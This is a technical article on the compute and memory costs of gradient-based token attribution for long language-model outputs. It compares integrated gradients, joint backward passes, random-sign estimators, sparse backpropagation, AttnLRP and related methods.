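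Attention weights form another large table. A layer in the example model has 32 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, and each one computes a weight for every pair of positions. Storing them all for 6,000 tokens would take 83 GB. FlashAttention, a widely used program for this step, avoids this by processing the table in small tiles without ever storing the whole table. It has its own backward pass, so ordinary gradients work with it and also use less memory.

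A program of this kind gives no access to its intermediate steps, which is a problem for attribution methods that need to see values inside the calculation or change the backward rule. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method that traces attribution through several turns of a conversation with an AI agent, ran all four of its models with a slower, standard version of attention because, according to the paper, the fast version was incompatible with saving the models' internal vectors. Liang and colleagues kept the memory savings by writing a tiled calculation for their own backward rule, which takes considerably more programming.

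Pan and colleagues measured the memory and time needed by their own method, which uses attention weights but no back-propagation. On a 4-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of context, storing the weights for every layer used a peak of 35.43 GiB and took 1.98 seconds. Recomputing each layer's weights when needed lowered the peak to 13.43 GiB but took 2.81 seconds.

### Integrated gradients multiplies the bill

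With K points on the line from the baseline to the real input, integrated gradients takes K × M backward passes for a full matrix. It needs only K forward passes, because the embeddings at each point are the same for every target, so one forward pass gives all M log-probabilities there.

With 20 points, the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for most networks, the 5,000-token example takes 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations if the software shares forward passes and cuts each backward pass short. That is almost 16 hours on the imaginary processor, or 31 hours without sharing. Even the five points that some recent work uses would take about four hours with sharing.

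On the IMDb reviews, integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds with Llama and 9.05 with Mistral, between 10 and 12 times as long as gradient × input. That wait is tolerable for a classifier's single label, but in generated text the same slowdown can apply to thousands of targets, which is why Pan and colleagues state that the method can take over 10 hours to explain one 5,000-token generation. This figure is in line with the operation count, but they don't give the number of integration points behind it. It may also be an extrapolation, because their timing plots show integrated gradients running out of memory at longer lengths.

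Their timing experiments used a machine with five Nvidia A800 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory. They varied the length of either the input or the generated text from 10 to 5,000 tokens and held the other at 100. In an evaluation on RULER, a set of long-context retrieval and tracking tasks, integrated gradients ran out of memory on most samples, so they could not measure how faithful its scores were.

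The out-of-memory failures are harder to explain than the running time. The main RULER results use contexts of 1,024 tokens, and under the assumption above, the stored values for one forward pass of that length would take about 5 GB of the 400 GB available. The generated response would add to this, but probably not enough to fill five GPUs. The implementation is a more likely cause. It may, for example, process many integration points in one batch and store a separate set of values for each. If so, running the points one at a time would have avoided the failures but taken even longer.

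Plain gradients are also slow, though less so. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* compared methods on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that reason about pictures. Computing the gradient of the output logits with respect to the image took 2.5 to 3.1 seconds for every 10 generated tokens. At 2.8 seconds per 10 tokens, a 5,000-token response would take 23 minutes, even if the passes didn't get slower as the response grew. Averaging attention weights took about 0.02 seconds per 10 tokens, but was much worse at predicting the effect of removing parts of the picture.

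### How attribution libraries loop over targets

Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, has a class for applying gradient methods to generated text. As of April 2026, its code processes the target tokens one at a time. For each target, it runs the model on the prompt plus the response tokens before that target. It then passes the target's log-probability at the last position to the chosen gradient method, which back-propagates to the embeddings. After the loop, Captum adds up the rows, one per target, to get a score for the whole response.

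The last row of the table shows this arrangement, which runs a new forward pass for every target. It keeps only one target's stored values in memory at a time, but with integrated gradients it repeats the forward passes as well as the backward ones, so K points and M targets require K × M of each.

Captum also discards much of what it computes. Each backward pass gives scores for the earlier response tokens as well as the prompt, but the code drops the response-token scores before storing the row. In the 5,000-token example, it drops 12.5 million of the 17.5 million scores. A user would need the dropped scores to see how a model's reasoning influenced its answer. If the user only wants the total for each prompt token, Captum still runs thousands of passes and immediately adds the resulting rows together.

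The design makes more sense for short outputs. When the user doesn't supply a response, Captum by default generates one with at most 25 tokens. With a 1,000-token prompt, the loop would then take about 8 seconds on the imaginary processor.

Captum handles ablation in a separate class. After each change to the prompt, it records the log-probability of every response token and their total, so one ablation fills a column of the matrix. The code steps through the response one token at a time, by default reusing stored results from previous steps. This takes about as much arithmetic as a single teacher-forced pass, but a GPU can't process the positions in parallel, so a long response will take much longer than it would in a single pass.

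Inseq also runs a backward pass for each output token. Pan and colleagues did the same when they extended single-token methods to longer outputs for comparison with their own. They computed a separate list of scores for each token of the final answer and averaged the lists. Leaving the reasoning out of the targets reduces the number of passes, but the scores then explain only the answer.

### Batching the passes

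GPUs are most efficient when they process many inputs together, so one way to speed up the backward passes is to handle several targets in one call. We could batch 16 copies of the sequence and back-propagate from a different target in each. PyTorch can also send several sets of gradients back through a single stored forward pass. This avoids storing 16 copies of the activations, but each set of gradients still needs its own working memory.

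Either approach reduces overhead, because the GPU reads each parameter matrix from memory once for the whole batch instead of once for each target, and the program issues fewer commands. This could make the calculation several times faster for a short prompt, where a single pass leaves most of the GPU idle. The speedup is much smaller for thousands of tokens, because a single pass usually keeps the GPU busy already.

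Batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because 16 targets still need 16 separate sets of gradients at every layer. It can even add arithmetic, because sequences in a batch normally have the same length, so the passes for early targets have to process padding or unused later tokens. Batching targets from neighboring positions together keeps this extra work small.

### Could sparse backward passes help?

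Some methods for training on long texts skip part of the backward pass through attention, where most pairs of positions contribute very little. If these methods also worked for saliency, each row of the attribution matrix would take less compute, but the number of rows would stay the same.

Pankov and Harik (2025), in *SUS backprop*, drop connections at random. If a position gives another position the attention weight W, their method keeps that connection in the backward pass with probability

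q = min(cW, 1)

where c is a constant that sets how many connections survive. It multiplies the slopes along every kept connection by 1/q to make up for those it dropped. A connection that survives a tenth of the time counts ten times when it does, so the average over many random draws is the true gradient. With c between 25 and 30 and sequences of 2,000 tokens, about 99% of the attention connections dropped out, and the variance of the gradient rose by only about 1%. They measured this on a model of 125 million parameters. Their implementation did not save time overall, because PyTorch's tools for sparse tables slowed down the forward pass, and they did not train a model with it.

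LazyFlash skips whole blocks of 128 positions during the backward pass through attention. It measures the size of the incoming gradients for each block, selects blocks at random while favoring those with the largest gradients, and rescales the blocks it keeps. On H200 GPUs, the backward pass through attention ran 2.8 times faster at 8,000 tokens and 5.7 times faster at 32,000. A complete training step ran 1.2 and 1.7 times faster at those lengths.

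The choice of which blocks to skip made a large difference. A model scored 29.64 on a test of long-text understanding after training with normal attention, and 30.24 with LazyFlash. When Deng and colleagues tried other rules that took about the same time, skipping blocks at random gave 21.18, and keeping the blocks that received the most attention gave 27.07. They conclude that a block can receive plenty of attention and still contribute almost nothing to the gradient. This is a reason for some caution about SUS backprop, which uses attention weights to decide what to keep, though it selects individual connections rather than blocks and corrects for the ones it drops.

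Neither paper tests saliency, and good results in training may not carry over to it. Training takes thousands of small steps, so random errors in the gradient tend to cancel. A saliency map usually comes from a single gradient, so any error stays in the map. We could average several random estimates of the gradient, but each estimate needs another backward pass.

The 1% figure for SUS backprop is the added noise relative to the variation that training gradients already have from using different batches of text. Saliency uses only one text, and its exact gradient has no such variation, so all of the added noise is error. A 1% increase in training noise could therefore be a large error in the score of an individual prompt token. Finding out how large would require comparing the sparse scores with the exact ones, which would be a simple experiment.

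LazyFlash's rule may suit saliency because, with a single target token, the gradients entering the top attention layer are zero at every position except the one that predicts the target. The method could skip all the other blocks in that layer without error. In lower layers the gradients spread to earlier positions, and the number of blocks it could safely skip would depend on the model and the text.

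Reducing the quadratic part of attention could save only a modest amount of computation at the lengths considered here. In the 5,000-token example, it accounts for about 13% of the operations in the separate passes, so removing it completely would still leave 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The saving is larger for very long contexts. At 60,000 tokens, attention makes up about two-thirds of the computation in a full-length backward pass, and removing it would make each pass about three times as fast, but a user who wanted every row would still have to run tens of thousands of passes.

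## Using fewer backward passes: summing, sampling and selecting target tokens

Many people who compute a full attribution matrix then sum or average its rows to see which parts of the prompt mattered to the response as a whole. With signed scores such as gradient × input, a single backward pass gives exactly the same totals. If a total is too coarse, a few passes with random weights, or from a few well-chosen target tokens, can be enough to answer many questions with a small fraction of the compute needed for the full matrix.

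### One pass gives the exact total

Let F₁ to F_M be the log-probabilities of the M target tokens, and let g₁ to g_M be their gradients at the embedding e of one source token. Differentiation is linear, so the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∇(F₁ + F₂ + … + F_M) = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M

TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* gives an example with two functions, x² and 1/x, whose slopes at x = 2 are 4 and −0.25. A single gradient call on both functions returns the sum of their slopes, 3.75.

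Gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, and a dot product can be taken before or after adding:

e · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) = e · g₁ + e · g₂ + … + e · g_M

Computing the left side takes one backward pass, while computing the right side takes M. In the "Capital of Peru" example, a backward pass from log p("is") + log p("Lima") gives 1.4 for "Capital", 0.2 for "of" and 2.6 for "Peru", which are the column sums of the matrix. The same holds for any fixed weights, so weighting each target by 1/M gives the average of the M maps.

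Apart from rounding, this is exact. Gradient × input may be a poor estimate of the effect of deleting a token, but adding up M separate maps doesn't improve the estimate.

Integrated gradients works the same way, because averaging slopes along a path and multiplying by the input difference are also linear operations. The M separate calculations must share a baseline, a path and a set of points. Generated tokens are also inputs to later predictions, so software can either move their embeddings from the baseline along with the prompt or keep them at their real values throughout. The joint calculation must treat them the same way as the separate calculations. It also includes tokens after a given target, but the mask prevents them from affecting that target.

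With K points, the total takes K backward passes instead of K × M. For the 5,000-token response and 20 points, the total takes under a minute on the imaginary processor, compared with almost 16 hours for the separate rows. The saving is the same for SmoothGrad, as long as every target uses the same noisy copies of the prompt.

### Where the shortcut fails

The shortcut works only if nothing nonlinear happens to the rows before we add them. The word "of" had a score of 0.3 for "is" and −0.1 for "Lima". Here are four ways to combine them:

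| What happens to each row before adding | Total for "of" | Is one pass enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | Yes |
| Take absolute values | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | No |
| Set negative scores to zero | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | No |
| Divide by the row's total absolute score | 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.27 | No |

The last of these, normalizing each row, is easy to overlook because it only divides the row by a constant. The constant is 1.0 for "is" and 3.5 for "Lima". If we knew these constants in advance, we could use 1/1.0 and 1/3.5 as weights in a single pass, but we have to compute the rows to find them. Normalizing also changes the result considerably. The raw total for "Peru" is almost twice the total for "Capital", but after normalizing it is only 17% larger.

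These operations cause no problems after summing. A program can take the absolute value of each column total or rescale the final map to run from 0 to 1.

One pass isn't enough for HETA, the curvature-based method of Pramanik and colleagues. Although they define the target for a run of several tokens as the sum of their log-probabilities, the formula can't treat that sum as a joint target, because it multiplies each source token's score by a weight that also depends on the target token before adding up the results. The compute needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, as they acknowledge.

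A joint pass also doesn't recover the sum of the separate gradient norms. Suppose two target tokens have gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at the same source token. Their norms add up to 2, but the summed gradient is (0, 0), which has a norm of 0. In general, the norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms, so a joint pass can understate a source token's total sensitivity but can't overstate it. The two are equal only if all the gradients point in the same direction.

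### Effects that cancel

A joint pass can give a source token a gradient of zero even when the token affects individual targets. In the example, a small change to the source token's embedding raises one target's log-probability and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the log-probability of the whole response stays the same. The zero is correct for the whole response, but it would be wrong to conclude that the token had no influence on either target.

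This could easily happen, for example, when a prompt includes "Answer in French" and the response begins in French but lapses into English halfway through. The word "French" makes the first half more likely and the second half less likely, so its total could be close to zero, even though it may be the most important word in the prompt for understanding the lapse.

Even without cancellation, the total doesn't show which output token depended on which input. To find where a wrong number in the third sentence came from, a user needs the scores for that number. Methods that trace influence back through the model's reasoning also need separate scores for each intermediate token.

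A compromise is to run one backward pass per sentence. If the 5,000-token response has 250 sentences of 20 tokens, the sentence-level matrix takes 250 passes, or a little over two minutes instead of 47. Effects can still cancel within a sentence, but the French and English halves of the response would be in different rows.

### Estimating sensitivity with random signs

An ordinary joint pass gives every target a weight of +1. Suppose we instead choose each target's weight independently at random, with +1 and −1 equally likely. If two targets have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the weighted gradients cancel when the weights match, and the squared norm of their sum is 0. When the weights differ, the sum is (2, 0) or (−2, 0), and its squared norm is 4. Both cases are equally likely, so the average squared norm is 2, the sum of the two separate squared norms.

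This works for any number of targets. If s₁ to s_M are the random signs, expanding the square gives

‖s₁g₁ + … + s_M g_M‖² = ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_M‖² + (terms such as 2s₁s₂ g₁ · g₂)

The product s₁s₂ is as likely to be −1 as +1, so over many draws the extra terms average to zero. We can therefore run K backward passes with fresh signs each time, compute the squared norm at every source token, and average the results.

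The accuracy depends on how similar the gradients are. If they are at right angles to one another, the extra terms vanish and one pass is exact. In the worst case, when many gradients point the same way, the typical error after K passes is about √(2/K) of the true value. Fifty passes reduce this to 20% or less. Each pass covers the whole sequence and takes about a second in the 5,000-token example, so fifty take about 50 seconds.

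The method estimates the sum of the squared norms, not the sum of the norms. A source token that affects one target with a norm of 10 scores 100, and so does one that affects 100 targets with a norm of 1 each. Adding the norms would give them 10 and 100. Squaring favors concentrated influence, which may suit someone looking for the source of a single fact but not someone looking for an instruction that shaped the whole response.

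The technique, Hutchinson's estimator, dates from 1989 and is common in research on training stable networks. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) wanted image classifiers whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, so they penalized the sum of the squared slopes in the Jacobian. Computing that sum exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for the ImageNet photo collection. They estimated it instead by running each backward pass on a randomly weighted sum of the outputs, with the weights drawn as a vector of length 1 rather than as random signs. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, one random pass per image gave nearly the same accuracy as the exact calculation, and training took about 1.3 times as long as usual.

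*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) applies this kind of estimate to language models, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses a version with normally distributed weights. Signs are a good choice for the weights because they have the lowest variance, according to *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026).

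All of these methods estimate one number for a whole Jacobian, whereas a saliency map would keep a separate squared norm for each source token. The algebra is the same, but there seems to be no published test of the per-token version on prompts and generated text. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026), which uses a single vector of random signs at each training step, warns that this estimate has considerable variance and relies on thousands of steps to smooth it out. A saliency map can average over only the passes we run for it, so good results in training don't show how many passes it would need.

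Random signs might be most useful alongside an ordinary joint pass. With gradient × input, averaging the squares of a source token's randomly signed totals gives the sum of the squared scores in its column. If that sum is large but the token's total from the ordinary pass is near zero, its effects must cancel. In the French example, "French" would show this pattern. We could then compute its whole column with one forward-mode pass or one ablation, without computing any rows.

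We can also pick K of the M target tokens at random, compute their rows exactly, and multiply the totals by M/K. Unlike random signs, this can estimate the sum of the norms, or of absolute or clipped scores, because we have the actual row for each sampled token. It works badly if a source token matters to only a few targets. If a date in the prompt affects just one of 5,000 output tokens, a sample of 50 has a 1% chance of including that token, and otherwise the date scores about zero.

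### When separate passes are unnecessary

*Integrated Gradients and Text Generation*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, describes a common method of computing attributions for each generated token and then averaging the results for the prompt. With 50 integration points and a 200-token response, this takes 10,000 backward passes. If the attributions are signed and share a baseline, backpropagating from the average log-probability gives the same result in 50 passes.

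Research papers often combine the maps for several target tokens, as Pan and colleagues did when they averaged the maps for a final answer's tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that reason about pictures, describes AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, as requiring one backward pass per target token. A full matrix does require that many passes, but a relevance pass can also start from several targets at once. If a benchmark then averages signed scores, counting a separate pass for every row makes the method look hundreds or thousands of times slower than it needs to be. Counting every pass is fair if the benchmark takes absolute values, clips or normalizes each row before averaging, or if it uses the rows for something else.

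It makes sense for a library to run one backward pass per output token, because some users of the same function may want separate scores for each token. Captum returns an object with a field for the scores of the whole sequence and an optional field for the scores of each output token. A user who reads only the whole-sequence scores could replace the separate passes with one joint pass.

Some recent work already uses a joint target. *ABLE* (2026) compares language models by how they respond to the words in multiple-choice questions. It sums the log-probabilities of an answer option's tokens and applies gradient × input to the sum, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the option's length. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) also uses the log-probability of the whole output as its target, and leaves punctuation and formatting tokens out of the scores. Liang and colleagues combine each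 source token's effects on the reasoning and the answer into one signed contribution, although their backward pass doesn't use ordinary gradients.

Tokens to which the model assigned high probability contribute little to the gradient of a joint target, because the gradient of each log-probability contains the factor (1 − p). In a long reasoning trace, an arbitrary choice between "So" and "Thus" may contribute more than a final answer with probability close to 1. If only the answer matters, it is better to leave the other tokens out of the target.

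### Masks that select part of a response

Sequence Salience, a prompt-debugging tool from Google researchers, lets users choose which output tokens to explain by clicking on the response. Tenney and colleagues describe a target mask, a list with a 1 for each output token to explain and a 0 for every other token. Their example code computes the loss (the negative log-probability) at every position and multiplies it by the mask. It then takes one gradient of the result and computes its L2 norm at each source token. Explaining a 20-token sentence therefore takes one backward pass, which matters because users expect to see the map soon after they click.

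Because the norm comes after the sum, the map can miss effects that cancel within the selected text. A user who suspects this can click on the words one at a time, which takes one backward pass per word. The reversed sign doesn't affect norms, but it would flip the sign of every gradient × input score if the software didn't correct for it.

The evidence for the tool consists of worked cases. In one, the developer of the restaurant prompt adds two principles, including one requiring clear advice about dietary restrictions. The model then outputs "Not suitable for you", and the map for that sentence highlights the new principle and the model's preceding analysis about equally. In another case, removing the calculation notes from a set of arithmetic examples makes the map focus more sharply on the relevant numbers, but the model still gets the arithmetic wrong.

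### Explaining one token

The simplest choice is a single target token, which takes one backward pass however long the response is. In their 2023 study of chain-of-thought prompting, Wu and colleagues used the first token of the final answer. They compared prompts whose examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answer, using 50 questions from each of four datasets. They computed scores for everything before the answer token, including the model's own reasoning.

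The researchers expected reasoning to raise the scores of the important words in a question, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reasoning lowered these scores on all four datasets and with every scoring formula. But it also made the scores steadier, so they changed less when the researchers reworded a question or sampled a new response. One exception was the smaller GPT-Neo, which didn't show the same steadiness on reworded questions about coin flips.

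One explanation they offer for the lower scores is that the influence is spread over more tokens. The model did badly on the arithmetic, though, and I would note that before adding anything about those results.

It answered only two of the 50 problems correctly with reasoning and one without, so the steadier scores mostly reflect how it reached wrong answers.

The final answer is a poor target if the mistake happened earlier. Tan and colleagues therefore applied their contrast of two logits at the first wrong token. They computed the map with one modified backward pass, even for the agent tasks, where the input averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

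Finding the target token took much more work than explaining it. Four language models each proposed the first wrong token, and people then checked the cases where at least two models agreed. On three of the four benchmarks, the saliency maps showed a cause for most of the failures that passed this filter. On mathematics problems, many failures remained unexplained even after a more detailed analysis.

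The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant part of the prompt. In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against that choice, but its score showed no such effect in the smallest model, though it did in a model with 4 billion parameters. Two of the researchers sorted the maps into these categories by hand, so the results depend partly on their judgment of what counts as a visible cause. A masking test gives firmer support, since hiding an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to change the model's prediction.

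### Scoring reasoning by its effect on the answer

A single target can also show which parts of a long reasoning trace are worth keeping. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, ICLR 2026) used the model's prediction of the correct answer as the target. It applied integrated gradients with 50 points, which takes 50 backward passes per trace if the answer is one target, regardless of how long the reasoning is. Scoring 817 traces with a 7-billion-parameter model took about 7 GPU-hours, or roughly 31 GPU-seconds each.

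They split each trace into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and computed two numbers for each segment of n tokens:

strength = (sum of the absolute scores) / √n

consistency = |sum of the signed scores| / (sum of the absolute scores)

Consistency directly measures cancellation, here between source tokens within a segment rather than between several targets. If a segment's scores are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, the signed sum is 0.1 and the absolute sum is 0.9, so the consistency is 0.11. If all the scores have the same sign, the consistency is 1.

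Between 30% and 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. Wang and colleagues then trained models on only the strong segments, leaving out those with consistency above 0.8, which they regard as shallow elaboration. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 46.9% accuracy, compared with 44.8% after training on complete traces, and its responses were 18% shorter.

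The accuracy gain is less solid than it looks from the average, which combines a rise from 26.7% to 40.0% on one competition set with a fall from 70.0% to 60.0% on another. Each change amounts to about four problems. With many responses sampled per problem, the gain shrank to 0.8 points. Filtering by consistency did not change accuracy in the main test, but it shortened the responses further.

In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use only two backward passes per trace. Their target is the log-probability of the correct answer, and their method, MIST, estimates two effects on it for each reasoning token. Necessity is how much the target would fall if the token's internal vector were set to zero. Sufficiency is how much the target would rise if the model were given none of the reasoning except that one vector, placed at the final position.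 Measuring either effect directly would take a forward pass for every token.

MIST approximates both measurements to first order. For necessity, it takes the dot product of each token's internal vector with its gradient, as in gradient × input. For sufficiency, it runs the model without the reasoning and finds the gradient at the final position. It then takes the dot product of that gradient with the difference between the reasoning token's vector and the vector already at that position. A weighted sum of targets in the first run can't replace this second pass, because the second pass starts from a different input.

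The researchers used the scores to shorten reasoning traces and trained models on the shortened traces. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.4% of its accuracy compared with training on full traces, and wrote 21.3% fewer tokens. When the researchers instead chose tokens by the L1 gradient norm at a single layer, the model lost 11.9% of its accuracy and wrote only 8.9% fewer tokens.

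That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice between norms and dot products, because MIST also combines many layers and adds the sufficiency score. In a separate test, removing one of the two scores or using a single layer lowered accuracy by up to several percentage points, so these other features explain part of the gap.

### Explaining a reward

The target doesn't have to be a probability. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from the output of a process reward model, a network that judges each step of a piece of reasoning. Their method, P2T, estimates how much the reward R for a step would change if a neutral token replaced one of the step's tokens:

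score = ∇R · (e − e₀)

Here e is the token's embedding and e₀ is the embedding of a padding token. This is integrated gradients computed at a single point, the real input. P2T then gives a larger share of the step's reward or penalty to the tokens with the largest absolute scores.

The paper describes its method as taking one forward and one backward pass, but that covers the reward for only one step. In a three-step trace, a token in the first step affects all three rewards, because the reward model takes the earlier steps as input when it scores the later ones. Backpropagating from the sum of the rewards would add these effects together, but for that token the formula uses only the effect on the first reward. Exact scores therefore require one backward pass per step, which is still far fewer than one per token.

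A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven benchmarks after training that rewarded only correct final answers. Giving every token the reward for its step raised this to 50.6%, and P2T raised it to 53.8%. Using the signs of the scores as well as their sizes lowered accuracy to 52.6%, which is surprising because the sign should show whether a token helped or harmed the step. The researchers suggest that the positive and negative parts don't balance within a step.

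The choice of neutral token mattered even more. Replacing the padding token with a vector of zeros lowered accuracy to 51.4%, and using the end-of-response token lowered it to 50.3%, slightly worse than not distinguishing between the tokens.

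## Changing the backward rules: relevance propagation, secant slopes and curvature

Summing the target scores reduces the number of backward passes, but each pass still computes ordinary derivatives. These describe the effects of tiny changes, so gradient × input can badly misjudge the effect of removing a token. Several methods keep the backward pass but replace some of its derivatives. Most need little more computation than an ordinary pass and can still explain a whole response at once.

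### Dividing up a logit

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, divides the target token's logit among the numbers in the layer below, according to how much each one contributed. It then divides those shares among the numbers in the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the embeddings. The shares are called relevance scores. They should add up to the same total in every layer, a principle called conservation, so a logit of 12 would give token scores that sum to 12.

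In a linear layer, each output is a sum of contributions from the inputs, so its relevance is divided in proportion to those contributions. Suppose an output equals 6 because one input contributed 8 and another −2. If the output has a relevance of 3, the first input gets 8/6 × 3 = 4 and the second gets −2/6 × 3 = −1, which sum to 3. An activation function transforms one number at a time, so all its relevance goes to its only input.

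*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for the harder parts of a transformer. In each attention head, every position has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one position's query by another's key gives an attention score. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values.

When two quantities that both depend on the input are multiplied, AttnLRP gives each of them half of the relevance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a small example. If an input X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, their product is 180. Setting X to zero removes 180, but gradient × input gives 360 because it counts the effect of X once through the query and again through the key. Halving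 the relevance given to each brings the total back to 180. An earlier version of LRP for transformers treated the attention weights as constants and gave all the relevance to the values, so a token received no relevance for directing attention to another token.

Normalization layers cause a different problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so scaling the vector barely changes the output. Gradient × input across the layer therefore sums to almost nothing, however large the logit. According to Achtibat and colleagues, about 99% of the relevance would be lost. AttnLRP follows earlier work in treating the divisor as a constant, which makes the layer linear and preserves the relevance.

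The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. If xᵢ is an attention score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × (R₁ + R₂ + …))

Two attention scores of 1 give weights of 0.5 each. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second 0, the scores receive relevances of 0.5 and −0.5, so the total falls from 1 to 0. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. The argument is fair, but the loss means that AttnLRP's token scores need not add up to the logit. Constant terms in linear layers also absorb some relevance, and *Revisiting LRP* identifies another loss in the positional encodings, which represent word order in a transformer.

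### The same rules as modified derivatives

AttnLRP's original software, a library called LXT, replaced PyTorch's backward calculation in every layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that most of this was unnecessary. If we define relevance as a value times its slope, ordinary back-propagation already follows the LRP rule in linear layers and AttnLRP's rule for softmax. Only three kinds of operation need different slopes:

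- An activation function f uses the ratio f(x)/x instead of its derivative.
- A product uses half of each ordinary slope.
- A normalization layer treats its divisor as a constant.

LXT's *How does the Input×Gradient Framework work?* illustrates the first change with SiLU, an activation function that many current models use. At x = 1, SiLU outputs 0.73 but has a slope of 0.93, so multiplying the slope by the input overshoots the output. The ratio of output to input is 0.73, and multiplying that by the input gives the output. Near x = −1.28, the slope is zero although the output is −0.28. The ratio there is 0.22, so relevance still passes back through the activation.

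This version is also faster than the original software, taking a little over half as long on a small BERT model and running about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. It avoids dividing by numbers that may be close to zero, whereas the explicit rules need a small added constant to do so safely. It is now the recommended approach in LXT, which still offers the explicit one.

AttnLRP requires only simple changes to attention's gradients. Relevance for a value passes through one product, so its gradient is halved, while relevance for queries and keys passes through two, so their gradients are divided by 4. Software can do these divisions outside the attention step without changing FlashAttention's backward program. AttnLRP can therefore keep FlashAttention's memory savings, which many methods that modify attention lose.

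Someone still has to replace the right operations in each new kind of model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates this by running LRP over the computation graph that the differentiation software has already built. The method looks up a rule for each elementary operation, so it doesn't need separate code for each architecture.

### Starting from several target tokens

AttnLRP needs one backward pass per target token only if we want a separate row of scores for each target. In the linear example, a relevance of 3 produced shares of 4 and −1. A relevance of 6 would produce 8 and −2, because the fractions 8/6 and −2/6 come from the forward pass and don't depend on the incoming relevance. The softmax rule also only multiplies the incoming relevance by numbers from the forward pass and adds the results.

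Suppose an activation receives a relevance of 3 from one target token and 5 from another. Passing down 8 together produces the same shares as passing down 3 and 5 separately and adding the results. Under teacher forcing, all the targets share one forward pass, so this holds at every layer. In the gradient version, we back-propagate from the sum of the target logits. As with ordinary gradients, we lose the separate row for each target, and effects on different targets can cancel.

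A sum of logits has the same drawback as a single logit, since a shift shared by all the logits changes it. Starting from log-probabilities avoids this, but the scores then don't add up to the log-probability. For example, if a two-word vocabulary has logits 2 and 0, the first word has a log-probability of −0.13. Back-propagation from that log-probability gives the two logits weights of 0.12 and −0.12, so the relevance entering the network is 0.12 × 2 − 0.12 × 0 = 0.24 rather than −0.13. The ranking of the tokens may still be useful, but the total has no simple meaning. Contrasting two candidate tokens works better, because the difference between their logits is meaningful.

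### Repeated evidence

Suppose two passages in a prompt both name Lima as the capital of Peru, and an attention head gives each of them half its weight. Lowering the attention score for one passage shifts weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. The ordinary gradients for both attention scores are therefore close to zero, even though lowering the two scores together would matter. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. If gⱼ is the effect of attention weight sⱼ on the target score, the slope for the attention score at position j is

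sⱼ × [s₁(gⱼ − g₁) + s₂(gⱼ − g₂) + …]

If two passages carry the same information, their g's are equal, so the difference between them is zero. The remainder depends on the other positions, which have tiny weights.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. It divides the attention scores by a number such as 2 before applying softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. For example, if three positions have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the usual weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the slope of the head's output with respect to the first score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the slope rises to 0.030, more than six times its usual value.

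GIM also halves the gradients at products and holds the normalization divisor constant. Holding the divisor constant corrects for another kind of self-repair. When we remove one component of a vector, the vector gets shorter, and normalization then amplifies the remaining components. Ordinary gradients include this compensation, which makes the removed component look less important.

GIM's larger scores may be an improvement if we want to know the effect of deleting both passages, which is what they are meant to reflect. If deleting only one passage would leave the answer unchanged, a score near zero is correct for that deletion. Edin and colleagues found the temperature adjustment by experiment and did not derive it from the effect of deleting both passages, so the size of the scores is not guaranteed to match that effect.

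PyHealth, a library of models for medical data, includes a version of GIM with a temperature of 2. For tokens, its code adds up the slopes at each embedding without multiplying them by the embedding. The resulting scores estimate the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, which differs from gradient × input.

### Carrying the target downward

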